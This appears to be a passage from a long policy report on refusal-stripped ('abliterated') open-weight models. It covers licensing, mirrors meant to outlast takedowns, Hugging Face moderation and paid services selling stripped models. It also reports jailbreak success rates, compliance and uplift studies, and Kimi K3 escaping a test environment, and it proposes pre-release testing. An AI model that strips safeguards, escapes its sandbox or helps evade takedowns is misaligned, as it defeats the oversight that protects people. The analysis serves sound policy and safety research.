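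Advocates of free software dislike such conditions for reasons close to Weidmann's. The Free Software Foundation, an American charity, told people in January 2025 not to use Llama 3.1. Slashdot quoted its complaint that the licence claims powers for the licensor that only elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has also said that Llama does not qualify. A comment on its post *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out that the Llama 4 licence withholds rights to some models from Europeans altogether. The critics have a point about legitimacy, because a company can put a sensible rule against stripping safety training and an arbitrary one against Europeans in the same document without a public vote on either.

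Many developers impose few conditions. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and share a work for any purpose, so long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. The permission is irrevocable, except that a user who sues over patents can lose the patent rights it grants. OpenAI released gpt-oss under this licence, so it could not make the demand that Meta made of Heretic. At most it could object to a misleading use of its name, because Apache 2.0 grants no trademark rights.

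In August 2026, about three months after the notice, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would concentrate on open-weight models again, starting with Muse Glimmer. The model uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Anyone can strip Muse Glimmer's safety behavior and publish the result without breaking this licence, so Meta doesn't have the licensing claim it had over Heretic's Llama models.

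Meta notes in its Llama FAQ that a website hosting a model may have its own rules. Those rules can apply even when the developer has given up its own control, but only to copies on that website.

### Mirrors and the plans to outlast a takedown

When it complied, the project also announced that it had set up a mirror in Germany, an identical copy of the program on another code host, and that it planned more elsewhere. Weidmann had told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available to the public in case platforms like Hugging Face took abliterated models down. With a mirror, people can still get the program if GitHub removes it. Meta or a government could write to the German host too, but would have to do so under German and European law and repeat the effort for each new mirror, which takes a few minutes to set up.

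The models are harder to keep available this way, because their files are very large and few sites will store them for free. According to Techyon, the project was therefore also developing technical ways to keep models made with Heretic accessible without relying on any single provider. If such a system worked, there would be no obvious recipient for a notice. An authority would have to look for the individuals who shared the files, as record companies did when people began to swap music online, in a campaign that was slow, expensive and unpopular.

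Pressure on hosts can still be useful despite such plans. Most people look for software in the obvious places, and a casual user who finds nothing on GitHub or Hugging Face may well give up. A mirrored program also needs somebody to keep it working on new models, and after Weidmann's death that job falls to others. Heretic is open source, so any competent programmer can take it over without asking permission.

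## Hosting and selling stripped models: Hugging Face and paid services

Far more people download stripped models than make them. Most find them on Hugging Face, and a small but growing number of companies will run one for any paying customer. Hosts can delete models and providers can refuse customers, but the effect of either step depends on how many copies exist and who holds them.

### How many there are, and why the counts differ

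Hugging Face listed about 600 models as abliterated in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR figures carried by WYSU. NPR also cited a finding by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Nebraska research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber models stripped in other ways. In September NCITE (2026) gave a lower total, "more than 5,000", probably because it rounded cautiously or used an older count. It also put the number of abliterated models in 2023 at zero, though people were already publishing models they had stripped by fine-tuning. Transformer reported more than 6,500 models in July, but that figure also covers models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic".

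Uploaders choose their own tags, so three studies did not rely on tags alone. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 models they knew to lack safeguards and inferred which others lacked them from the older models and training data used to build them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched by keyword, looked through the accounts of known producers, and used an AI model to sort the results. All three count repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores uploads.

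| Study | Data up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, even if it never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Any text model that matches a keyword |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets |

All three totals are too high as counts of distinct stripped models. The most popular entry in Lin's list, with more than 19 million downloads, is an early Mistral model that was never stripped because its developer released it without safeguards. Sokhansanj's keyword "roleplay" also matches models for interactive fiction whose makers may not have removed the refusals. More than half of the repositories in that study hold files in a format meant for home computers, and many of these are repackaged copies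 of other entries.

The 3,471 originals that 10a Labs identified are the best estimate of how often someone has stripped a model and published the result. That number is uncertain because the firm did not check the AI model's sorting by hand. The studies also miss stripped models whose name or ancestry does not reveal the stripping, and those that people have not published.

Stripped models make up less than half of one per cent of the models on Hugging Face, even by the largest of these counts. AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, counted more than 2.9 million models there in July 2026. Sokhansanj tracked about 43 million downloads across the whole set of stripped models, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular ordinary model from Alibaba. The number of stripped models is also a poor guide to danger. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the entries are small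 models of three to eight billion parameters, and a single stripped copy of GLM-5.3 could matter more than thousands of those.

### Why deleting the original changes little

After someone uploads a stripped model, other people usually compress it to fit on an ordinary computer and post the smaller versions under their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for every original. One producer had published 192 originals, from which others had made about 1,800 copies. If Hugging Face closed that account, it would remove about 6% of all originals but leave the copies in place.

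At least 1,055 accounts had published a stripped model, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated than publishing, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs therefore regards the copiers as the bottleneck in the supply.

Acting against them would have drawbacks and limited effect. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, and closing it would remove those too. Another account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection ended, but according to 10a Labs, versions of its models survive elsewhere. The work is also largely automated, so a new volunteer could take it over.

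### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's ban on models for attacking computer systems covers only models designed for that purpose. Weidmann told Transformer that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". On that view, the ban does not cover a general stripped model, because it has no particular purpose.

However, Hugging Face has other grounds for removal. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must reduce the risk before they post anything that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. This duty depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its maker intended, and an uploader who has removed the safeguards has not reduced that risk. Hugging Face can also remove models case by case when they fit none of the forbidden categories, according to ConductAtlas's entry on moderation.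 The company could therefore remove most stripped models under its present rules, but it has mostly chosen not to.

Some of that restraint is deliberate. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face accepts that it has less control over risk when it favours openness, and presents openness as a way to decentralise power. Its community policy announcement stressed consent, both to what users see and to how others depict them. Consent is a good test for a program that undresses a real person in a photograph, because that person can object, but it helps little with a stripped text model, which has no identifiable victim when someone uploads it.

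Enforcement is also lax. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face relied on users to report bad models and did not look for them itself. AI Forensics found undressing models still on the site in 2026, although their purpose was obvious and the policy's concern with consent clearly applied to them.

### One removal in October 2026

In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 with "for offensive cyber" in its name. A second stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without those words in its name, stayed on the site, as did the uploader's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model. Transformer reported that users must accept conditions before opening the second GLM-5.3, which the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

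If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, the uploader could avoid the rule by changing the name. But a different account was still advertising another GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why the two models were treated differently. The most likely explanation is that someone complained only about the removed model, which would fit the reliance on user reports that Lin's team described.

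A change of owner could affect this. Nvidia, the chipmaker, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. That implies revenue of only about $150 million a year for a company that polices nearly three million models. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) put completion in the first half of 2027, although Transformer wrote in November as though the purchase had already happened.

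Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open to all models and computing platforms, but it is unclear how this applies to stripped models. Nvidia could afford much more moderation, and it depends on the US government's goodwill for permission to export its chips. But it also sells the hardware people use to run open-weight models, stripped or not, so it has a commercial reason to leave stripped models alone.

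### Abliteration.ai and the market for access

The start-up Abliteration.ai began selling a stripped version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. The company is based in Palo Alto, California, and started in 2025, according to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Plans start at $20 a month, according to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026).

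According to its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company's customers include red teams (who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), content moderators, researchers, makers of training data and defence contractors. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) adds analysts of malicious software and banks that want to test their own AI agents. These customers have real needs that ordinary models sometimes fail to meet, as Hugging Face found when it came under attack.

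The service has few fixed limits. Its models refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they produce no images or video. The company also sells a "policy gateway" that lets a customer set its own rules, give each project a separate key and keep audit logs. A bank could use the gateway to stop its employees from misusing the model, but the gateway does not stop a customer who signs up in order to misuse it. The company advertises that it keeps no customer data by default. This appeals to a bank with secrets to protect, but it would leave investigators little to examine after a crime. The company could still screen requests as they arrive.

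Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected the day after the launch. According to 商傳媒, he was alarmed that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and shocked that American technology was helping people develop and run the models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcaster, feared a grey market in which companies shop for jailbroken models.

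Defenders of the company can reply that the dangerous capabilities were already public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the unaltered model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The tests were done at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. A skilled attacker therefore gains little from paying for a stripped version. The reply is weaker for people with less skill or money because, as Pixel Magazine points out, a service that spares customers the hardware and the enormous download also makes misuse easier. McGuire's complaint about American involvement also suggests a remedy, since an American regulator can act against a company in Palo Alto.

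Abliteration.ai's competitors include Venice.ai, which, according to 10a Labs, sells stripped models alongside mainstream ones and paid a well-known hobbyist to make one of them. Other people then posted 73 repackaged versions of that model on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it without going through Venice.ai. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large reseller of AI services. A year later, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* was offering stripped versions of GLM-5.3 from several providers through a single account.

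### Labels and gated downloads

The mildest thing a host could do is require a label. Hugging Face already has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag for unsuitable models, which ConductAtlas describes as a form of content gating. A specific label for refusal removal would protect people who might choose a stripped model by mistake, such as a shop that wants a small, free model for its customer service. It would hardly inconvenience legitimate users, and few would leave because of it. It would not stop anyone who wants a stripped model, and might help them find one. The label would also make stripped models easier to count, and Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, wants governments to track the distribution of these models. The label would be of little use unless every repackaged copy of a model also had it.

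Before downloading a gated model, a user may only have to tick a box, as with many such models, or may have to give a name and a reason and wait for approval. Ticking a box deters hardly anyone. Requiring approval would turn away impulsive users and leave a record for investigators, though a careful criminal would give a false name. The burden would fall on students, independent researchers and people in countries where interest in an uncensored model is itself risky. Somebody would also have to judge the applications, which a volunteer uploader is badly placed to do.

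Copies are the main weakness here too. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who repost a model often drop the original publisher's login requirements. People who encounter a gate on the original can therefore turn to an open copy on the same site. Hugging Face could automatically apply the gate to derivatives when an uploader declares the parent model, and could press the few large copiers to declare it every time.

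### Removing some models or all of them

Hugging Face now removes models roughly according to their stated purpose. Applying this policy consistently would stop people from openly advertising models for crime on a mainstream site. It would also take models away from honest security testers, who describe their work in much the same words as attackers do. Most users would move to a similar model with a blander description, and uploaders would learn to write blander descriptions.

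A host can make this test harder to evade by considering more than a model's name. When GitHub enforces its ban on AI projects for child abuse images, terrorist propaganda and nonconsensual sexual images, it considers how a project is configured as well as how its makers market it. Hugging Face could likewise check whether someone trained a model on attack code or published examples of working ransomware. That would distinguish some attack models from general ones, but the general ones would stay up, and they can do much of the same work.

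Removing every stripped model would affect casual users most, because they could no longer find one through an ordinary search. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is quite different from making such models available to everyone. Removal would also affect people with legitimate uses. A researcher at NCITE told NPR that police may want a stripped model to simulate a terrorist attack. Safety researchers need such models to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. Novelists and people who want an uncensored account of Chinese politics would also lose access.

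The host would also have to identify the stripped models. If it searched for tags, uploaders would stop using them. Lin's team ruled out testing every model because each takes at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one machine would need about 55 years for the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. A thousand machines would need about three weeks, which a company of Nvidia's size could manage, and testing new uploads would take much less work. But testing cannot establish why a model fails to refuse, so a ban based on test results alone would also cover models that never had safety training.

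A ban by Hugging Face alone would inconvenience software developers less than the company's size suggests, because many users would find the same models elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models in their study on at least one of five other hosts, chiefly OpenCSG and Alibaba's ModelScope. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own online library. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications built on stripped models mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. People with some patience could also use Heretic to strip models themselves.

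A narrower rule would remove only the stripped versions of the most capable models. These are the hardest to make at home and the most expensive to store, so users would have fewer other ways to get them. The rule would also leave up the small models that hobbyists mostly use. The host would need to set a defensible capability threshold and revise it often.

### Customer checks by providers

A provider can ask customers who they are before selling them access. For a stripped model, that could mean verifying a company's registration, asking what work it does, and watching for requests that don't fit that work. Anthropic did something similar with a much stronger model when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Such checks would stop anonymous buyers from cheaply renting the largest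 stripped models. A bank's security team would pass them easily, but a freelance tester or a researcher without an institution might fail. Every customer would give up some privacy, and the provider would have to keep some records, which conflicts with a promise to retain nothing.

Rejected customers could rent computing power and run the free weights themselves, but that takes more skill and money than a monthly subscription. Trying another seller would be easier. AllModels advertises automatic fallback from one provider to the next. Under such an arrangement, the provider that runs the model may never learn who is using it, so the reseller, which holds the customer's account, would have to do the checks. A law could require checks by every reseller and provider in one country, but customers could still pay a service abroad.

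## Measuring harm and benefit: the counter-terrorism benchmark and studies of stripped models

Hosts and providers can make stripped models harder to get, but doing so also hinders honest users somewhat. Whether restricting access is justified depends on what the models let people do that they could not do otherwise. Several groups have measured how readily stripped models answer harmful requests, but there is much less evidence about how much the answers help anyone, and even less about the models' benefits.

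### The counter-terrorism pilot

The most direct evidence on terrorism comes from Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a 1 July press release on the pilot of a new benchmark, or standard set of test questions. The organisation put nearly 2,500 requests to 27 leading models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded the responses. The requests covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse (151 in the press release) on the organisation's own list. Each test was a single prompt in English, with no jailbreak, follow-up question or second attempt after a refusal.

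The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, suspects that developers trained their models on the questions they expected people to ask.

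The testers presented their requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. The models complied with 17% of requests when the purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was the same. An attacker willing to lie therefore gets a good deal of help from ordinary models and has less to gain from a stripped one.

Two of the 27 were stripped models that other people had made and put online. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The press release doesn't include rates for their unaltered versions, so it is unclear how much of that compliance came from the stripping. It lists two Mistral models alongside them at the bottom of the ranking.

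Two models are a very small sample of the thousands in circulation, and each of the two answered only about 90 requests if the testers divided them evenly. Hadley regards all the figures as lower bounds, because real users ask follow-up questions and try again. That is reasonable for the ordinary models, but a model that already complies with everything cannot comply more often when the user persists. Longer conversations would therefore probably narrow the gap between ordinary and stripped models.

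### Compliance and uplift

A model complies when it answers a harmful request. It provides uplift if the answer helps the person more than ordinary public sources would. A confident but wrong answer is compliance without uplift, and so is a correct one that anybody could have found in a few minutes.

To tell the two apart, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each prompt and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. It then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the grade also had to account for the answer's accuracy. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift, while 43% were something other than a full refusal, so roughly a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals added little or nothing to a web search.

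On the most dangerous subjects, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is worrying, though a model needed only one such answer to be counted.

Comparing a model's answers with web search is a better measure than counting refusals. But it only compares texts, so it can overstate the risk, since an attack also takes materials, practical skill and nerve. It can also understate the risk, because a single answer doesn't show what a model might contribute over weeks of conversation. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the research centre NCITE, told NPR in the report carried by WYSU that he was more worried about how chatbots can egg users on. He said some abliterated models are cheerfully enthusiastic, which could affect somebody with no other social contact. Search engines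 don't encourage users this way, but nobody has yet shown how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

The press release reports only compliance for the two stripped models. Its evidence on uplift is for all 27 models as a group, and nearly all of these are ordinary models that a restriction on stripping would not affect.

Sokhansanj's 2025 study of Hugging Face repositories, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, has a similar gap, because compliance rates don't measure how much help a model gives. It tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests written for the study, about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. The study is better evidence than the pilot that removing refusals works as advertised, because it covers ten times as many stripped models and gives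 a baseline. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. Larger models generally know more, so two models with the same compliance rate may give very different amounts of help.

### Hacking tests on GLM-5.3

Uplift is easier to measure in hacking, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that Abliteration.ai had begun selling in stripped form. Vonk (2026) relays the detailed results in *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test, a model had to build a complete exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into a working attack, for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could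 easily be chance.

In a second test of 100 tasks on other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, released only months earlier, did so in none. An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

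These results show what a person could do with a GLM-5.3 that never refused, but not that the person would need a stripped copy. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200, which is trivial for a criminal group. But the simple techniques in Anthropic's tests already worked at least 64% of the time, so stripping could have raised the success rate by at most 36 percentage points.

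Stripping would have added even less to the previous version, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the unaltered model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is more cautious and rates the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". On present evidence, a rule against stripped models would do little to prevent hacking with either version.

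It is also unclear how quickly such a capability leads to attacks. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming forecasts, but victims often take more than a month to notice an intrusion, and investigators can rarely tell which model wrote an attacker's code.

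### Evidence of actual misuse

Lin and colleagues came closer to observing misuse in their 2025 study of cybercrime. They identified 11,598 models without safeguards and looked for products that ran on them. They searched seven directories of AI tools and traced the models behind 188 web applications, 52 of which used models without safeguards. They found another 229 such applications on GitHub, mostly for uncensored chat, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals.

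The forum listings are good evidence that criminals want these models and share the skills to use them. The applications are harder to judge because the study counts erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, although both are legal in many countries when they involve only adults. Some of the role-play it found involved children, which is much more serious. The team also checked its method by testing a random sample of 84 of the 11,598 models, and all 84 were uncensored. This supports the "uncensored" label, but the total includes models that nobody stripped.

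Evidence about violence is weaker still. Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 public cases in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links the cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The published summary does not show that any of the attackers used a stripped model, or that any attack would not have happened without AI. Many of the cases could have involved ordinary chatbots, since NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular ones despite their guardrails.

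NPR also mentions a message that the Counter Extremism Project, a counter-terrorism non-profit, found in a pro-ISIS chat room. Its writer claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known building. The claim may have been true or a boast, and NPR does not report any attack that followed.

### Whether terrorists would want a stripped model

Three British security scholars set out the sceptical case in 2026, before the pilot appeared. They start from what a technology lets its users do, which may differ from what its maker intended. In the 1970s, for instance, the Provisional IRA found that a cheap Swiss parking timer could reliably control bombs. The scholars argue that terrorists usually choose tools that, like the timer, are easy to get, simple and dependable. They think generative AI helps terrorists do familiar things faster, such as writing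 propaganda or researching a target, but they see little evidence that it gives them new abilities.

They are especially doubtful about exotic weapons. Making and using a chemical or biological weapon takes skill that a written answer cannot supply. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has never shown a serious ability to use them.

The scholars also worry about overestimating hypothetical threats, which takes money and attention away from present ones. Fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Later, leaders warned of devastating cyberattacks while terrorists were attacking people with knives and vehicles.

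Other specialists are similarly cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use whatever AI is built into everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* criticises a tendency to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

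Hadley agrees with nearly all of the three scholars' reasoning but thinks it leads to the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and adaptable, a stripped model on a private computer is close to ideal. It is also hard to detect, because there is no account or record of the conversation, and no company can withdraw access. Hadley adds that someone who is radicalising alone may get many small pieces of help, such as correcting a mistake or overcoming a hesitation, and that these can add up, whereas sceptics tend to imagine one decisive answer that turns a harmless person into a bomber.

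This reply is weak because no single model has all of the properties Hadley lists. A small stripped model is cheap and private, but it contains less knowledge and makes more mistakes. The largest models are expensive and difficult to run. Hadley accepts that an individual can't run Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, at home. Hadley expected somebody to offer stripped models of this size as a hosted service, and Abliteration.ai soon did so with GLM-5.3. But a hosted service requires an account with a provider, and avoiding that was much of the attraction.

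Hadley's argument about timing is stronger. People are prosecuted for what they did months or years earlier, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence about models released this year. The sceptics' account of what terrorists have preferred is persuasive for now, but it will become less persuasive as models that can run on a laptop improve.

### Security work, testing and private use

Computer security provides the best evidence that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. In explaining the safeguards on its Fable models, Anthropic accepts that many high-risk activities are part of security professionals' daily work. Testers develop exploits and move from machine to machine inside a network because real attackers do. The difference is who is doing it and with whose permission, and a model cannot reliably establish either from a prompt.

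*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to help the writer's team with security work, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. The letter compares this with the attack on Hugging Face, which came accidentally from OpenAI. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight it.

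These cases support giving defenders a permissive model. They are weaker evidence for giving them a stripped one, because GLM-5.2 rarely refuses such work in its original form. A stripped model is most useful to a defender when every suitable open-weight model tends to refuse such work and there is no time to apply for a vetted version of a closed model. It isn't clear how often both conditions hold.

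Safety testers have a stronger need. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on the model. With an open-weight model, the evaluators could have removed the refusals and continued. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also points out that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights. None of this requires anyone to publish a stripped model, since a competent laboratory can make one and keep it private. Publication mainly helps researchers who lack the skill or computing power to make their own.

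There is less evidence for police use. Hunter, who suggested to NPR that police could use stripped models to simulate terrorist attacks, gave no example of a force that had tried it. NCITE itself has used stripped models officially once, in a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. One member, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that the software was available on "kind of the black market", though NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

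An unaltered open-weight model already gives ordinary users the privacy and control they value. Removing its refusals also lets them ask about subjects the developer chose to avoid, without explaining themselves to anyone.

People use much of that freedom for sexual content. NPR reported that several people on X described making pornography with abliterated models, and erotic role-play was prominent in what Lin's team found. Private use of legal material by adults harms nobody else, so a fair account of restriction has to count its loss, even though some people will not regard it as a benefit worth protecting. The size of that loss is unknown because private use is as hard to observe as misuse.

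### Lost performance after refusal removal

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks. If the damage were severe, compliance rates would overstate how dangerous stripped models are, and the models would also be less useful to honest people.

Findings conflict on whether removing safety training makes models perform worse. Sokhansanj, summarising earlier research, writes that it did not substantially lower scores on general tests. Hadley, citing more recent work, reports that stripped models can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals, and that the results are least certain for the largest models. Researchers have now selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent such removal.

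Both accounts could be right. People remove refusals by several methods and with varying skill, and an average score on general tests can hide damage in one area. Many users also run a compressed copy, which may lose some accuracy even if no one has stripped it. To measure the damage from refusal removal, a tester has to compare a stripped model with its original at the same level of compression.

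A moderate loss of capability offers little protection. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which a team produced basic malicious software with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Each request to the second model presumably looked less suspicious than the whole project would have. A change in behavior matters more to safety testers, because a stripped copy that acts differently from the original is an unreliable guide to what the original can do.

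### The missing comparisons

A better study would compare people's results instead of models' answers. Researchers could give volunteers of similar skill difficult tasks, such as breaking into a test network or doing harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as dangerous work. One group would have only a search engine. A second would have an unaltered model and could reword requests or try to jailbreak it. A third would have the same model with its refusals removed.

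Suppose that 20% of the first group finished the tasks, 35% of the second and 38% of the third. AI would have added 18 percentage points, but removing refusals would account for only three of them. Restricting stripped models would then have little effect. If only 22% of the second group had finished, removal would account for 16 of the 18 points, and the case for restriction would be much stronger. None of the studies above can distinguish these situations, because none reports all three results for the same tasks.

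Investigators of real incidents could also record which model the attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether it ran on the attacker's own machine or through a paid service. Recording only that the attacker used "AI" is of little help in deciding what to do about stripped models. Where the model ran matters because a service provider might have been able to stop the attacker.

To measure the benefit, security teams could log how often a model refuses authorised work, how long the refusal delays them, and whether a vetted closed model or an unaltered open one solves the problem. They could then tell whether they need stripped models or only a quicker way to get permission. For the newest open-weight models, the main unknown is what they can still do once their refusals are removed, and Hadley wants developers to test this before release and publish the results.

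## Duties on developers before an open release

Restrictions on tools and hosts act on weights that are already public, but the developer has full control of the weights before publication. Several proposals would therefore regulate the release of models instead of the techniques that remove their refusals. A developer would have to find out what its model can do after someone strips its safety behavior, and could publish the weights only if the answer was acceptable. Nobody would need to censor papers or track down copies of the weights. However, honest users would also be denied the weights of any model that failed.

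### Whether testing an open model is pointless

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) rejects the common view that safety testing before an open release is futile. People who hold this view argue that the tests examine a model with its guardrails in place, while criminals will use a copy without them, so a good result doesn't show how that copy will behave. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI demonstrated the problem by asking a Chinese model with its guardrails removed for help in starting a polio pandemic. The model answered, though that alone doesn't establish that the answer would have worked.

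MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output, so the chance of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptics' objection. A company can shut down an altered model on its own machines, and the sceptics' complaint was that the test gives a regulator the wrong information.

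MacCarthy is more convincing about ordinary use. Most people run an open-weight model without modifying it, and it can do damage even when the user isn't malicious. Security researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped their test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system. Testing the unmodified model can reveal accidents of that kind.

A tester assessing the risk of deliberate misuse can remove the model's safeguards first. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it, even if the released version refuses harmful requests. The sceptics' argument then supports this different test, which they have no obvious reason to oppose.

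A test that strips a model's refusals before release can measure how much work the removal takes or what the model can do afterwards. The second result matters more. A competent team can remove the refusals from almost any open-weight model, so the first result will usually be the same, but stripped models differ greatly in ability.

### From a test result to a decision

Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or gradual release) and a red zone (no release for now). To apply the scheme, a developer first decides, for each kind of harm, what result would rule out publication. It should decide this before seeing any results, because a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to relax that standard.

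The developer, or an outside auditor with full access to the weights, removes the model's refusals and tries to bring out as much dangerous ability as possible. The tester then compares the result with what people can already get from search engines, closed models and other open-weight models. The difference is the marginal risk, or the risk that this release adds.

Suppose a developer has 100 problems that require the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and decides not to publish any model that solves 50 or more. The best stripped model already in circulation solves 30. In an ordinary test, with its refusals in place, the new model solves five and declines the rest, but that score doesn't show how many it could solve once stripped. If it then solves 34, it adds little to what anyone can download today, and the developer can publish it. If it solves 60, the weights should stay private.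 If it solves 45, it is below the limit, but the testers had a few weeks and attackers will have years and better tools. A developer that allows a margin of ten would treat 45 as 55 and restrict the release.

A developer can restrict a release by selling access through its own service, or by giving the weights only to vetted researchers or approved users. It can widen access later, but it can't reverse full publication. Delay is useful when defenses will improve in the meantime. For example, companies that make DNA to order might start screening their customers' requests, or software makers might use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. Tse and colleagues therefore include a society's ability to absorb harm in the threshold, so a score that is unacceptable this year could be acceptable later.

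Comparing each release only with existing models can miss a large cumulative increase. In the example, if five successive releases each solved four more problems than the last, each would look like a small addition, but together they would raise the best available score from 30 to 50. Tse and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect and want developers to review it periodically. Developers also need a fixed ceiling that doesn't rise with their competitors' releases.

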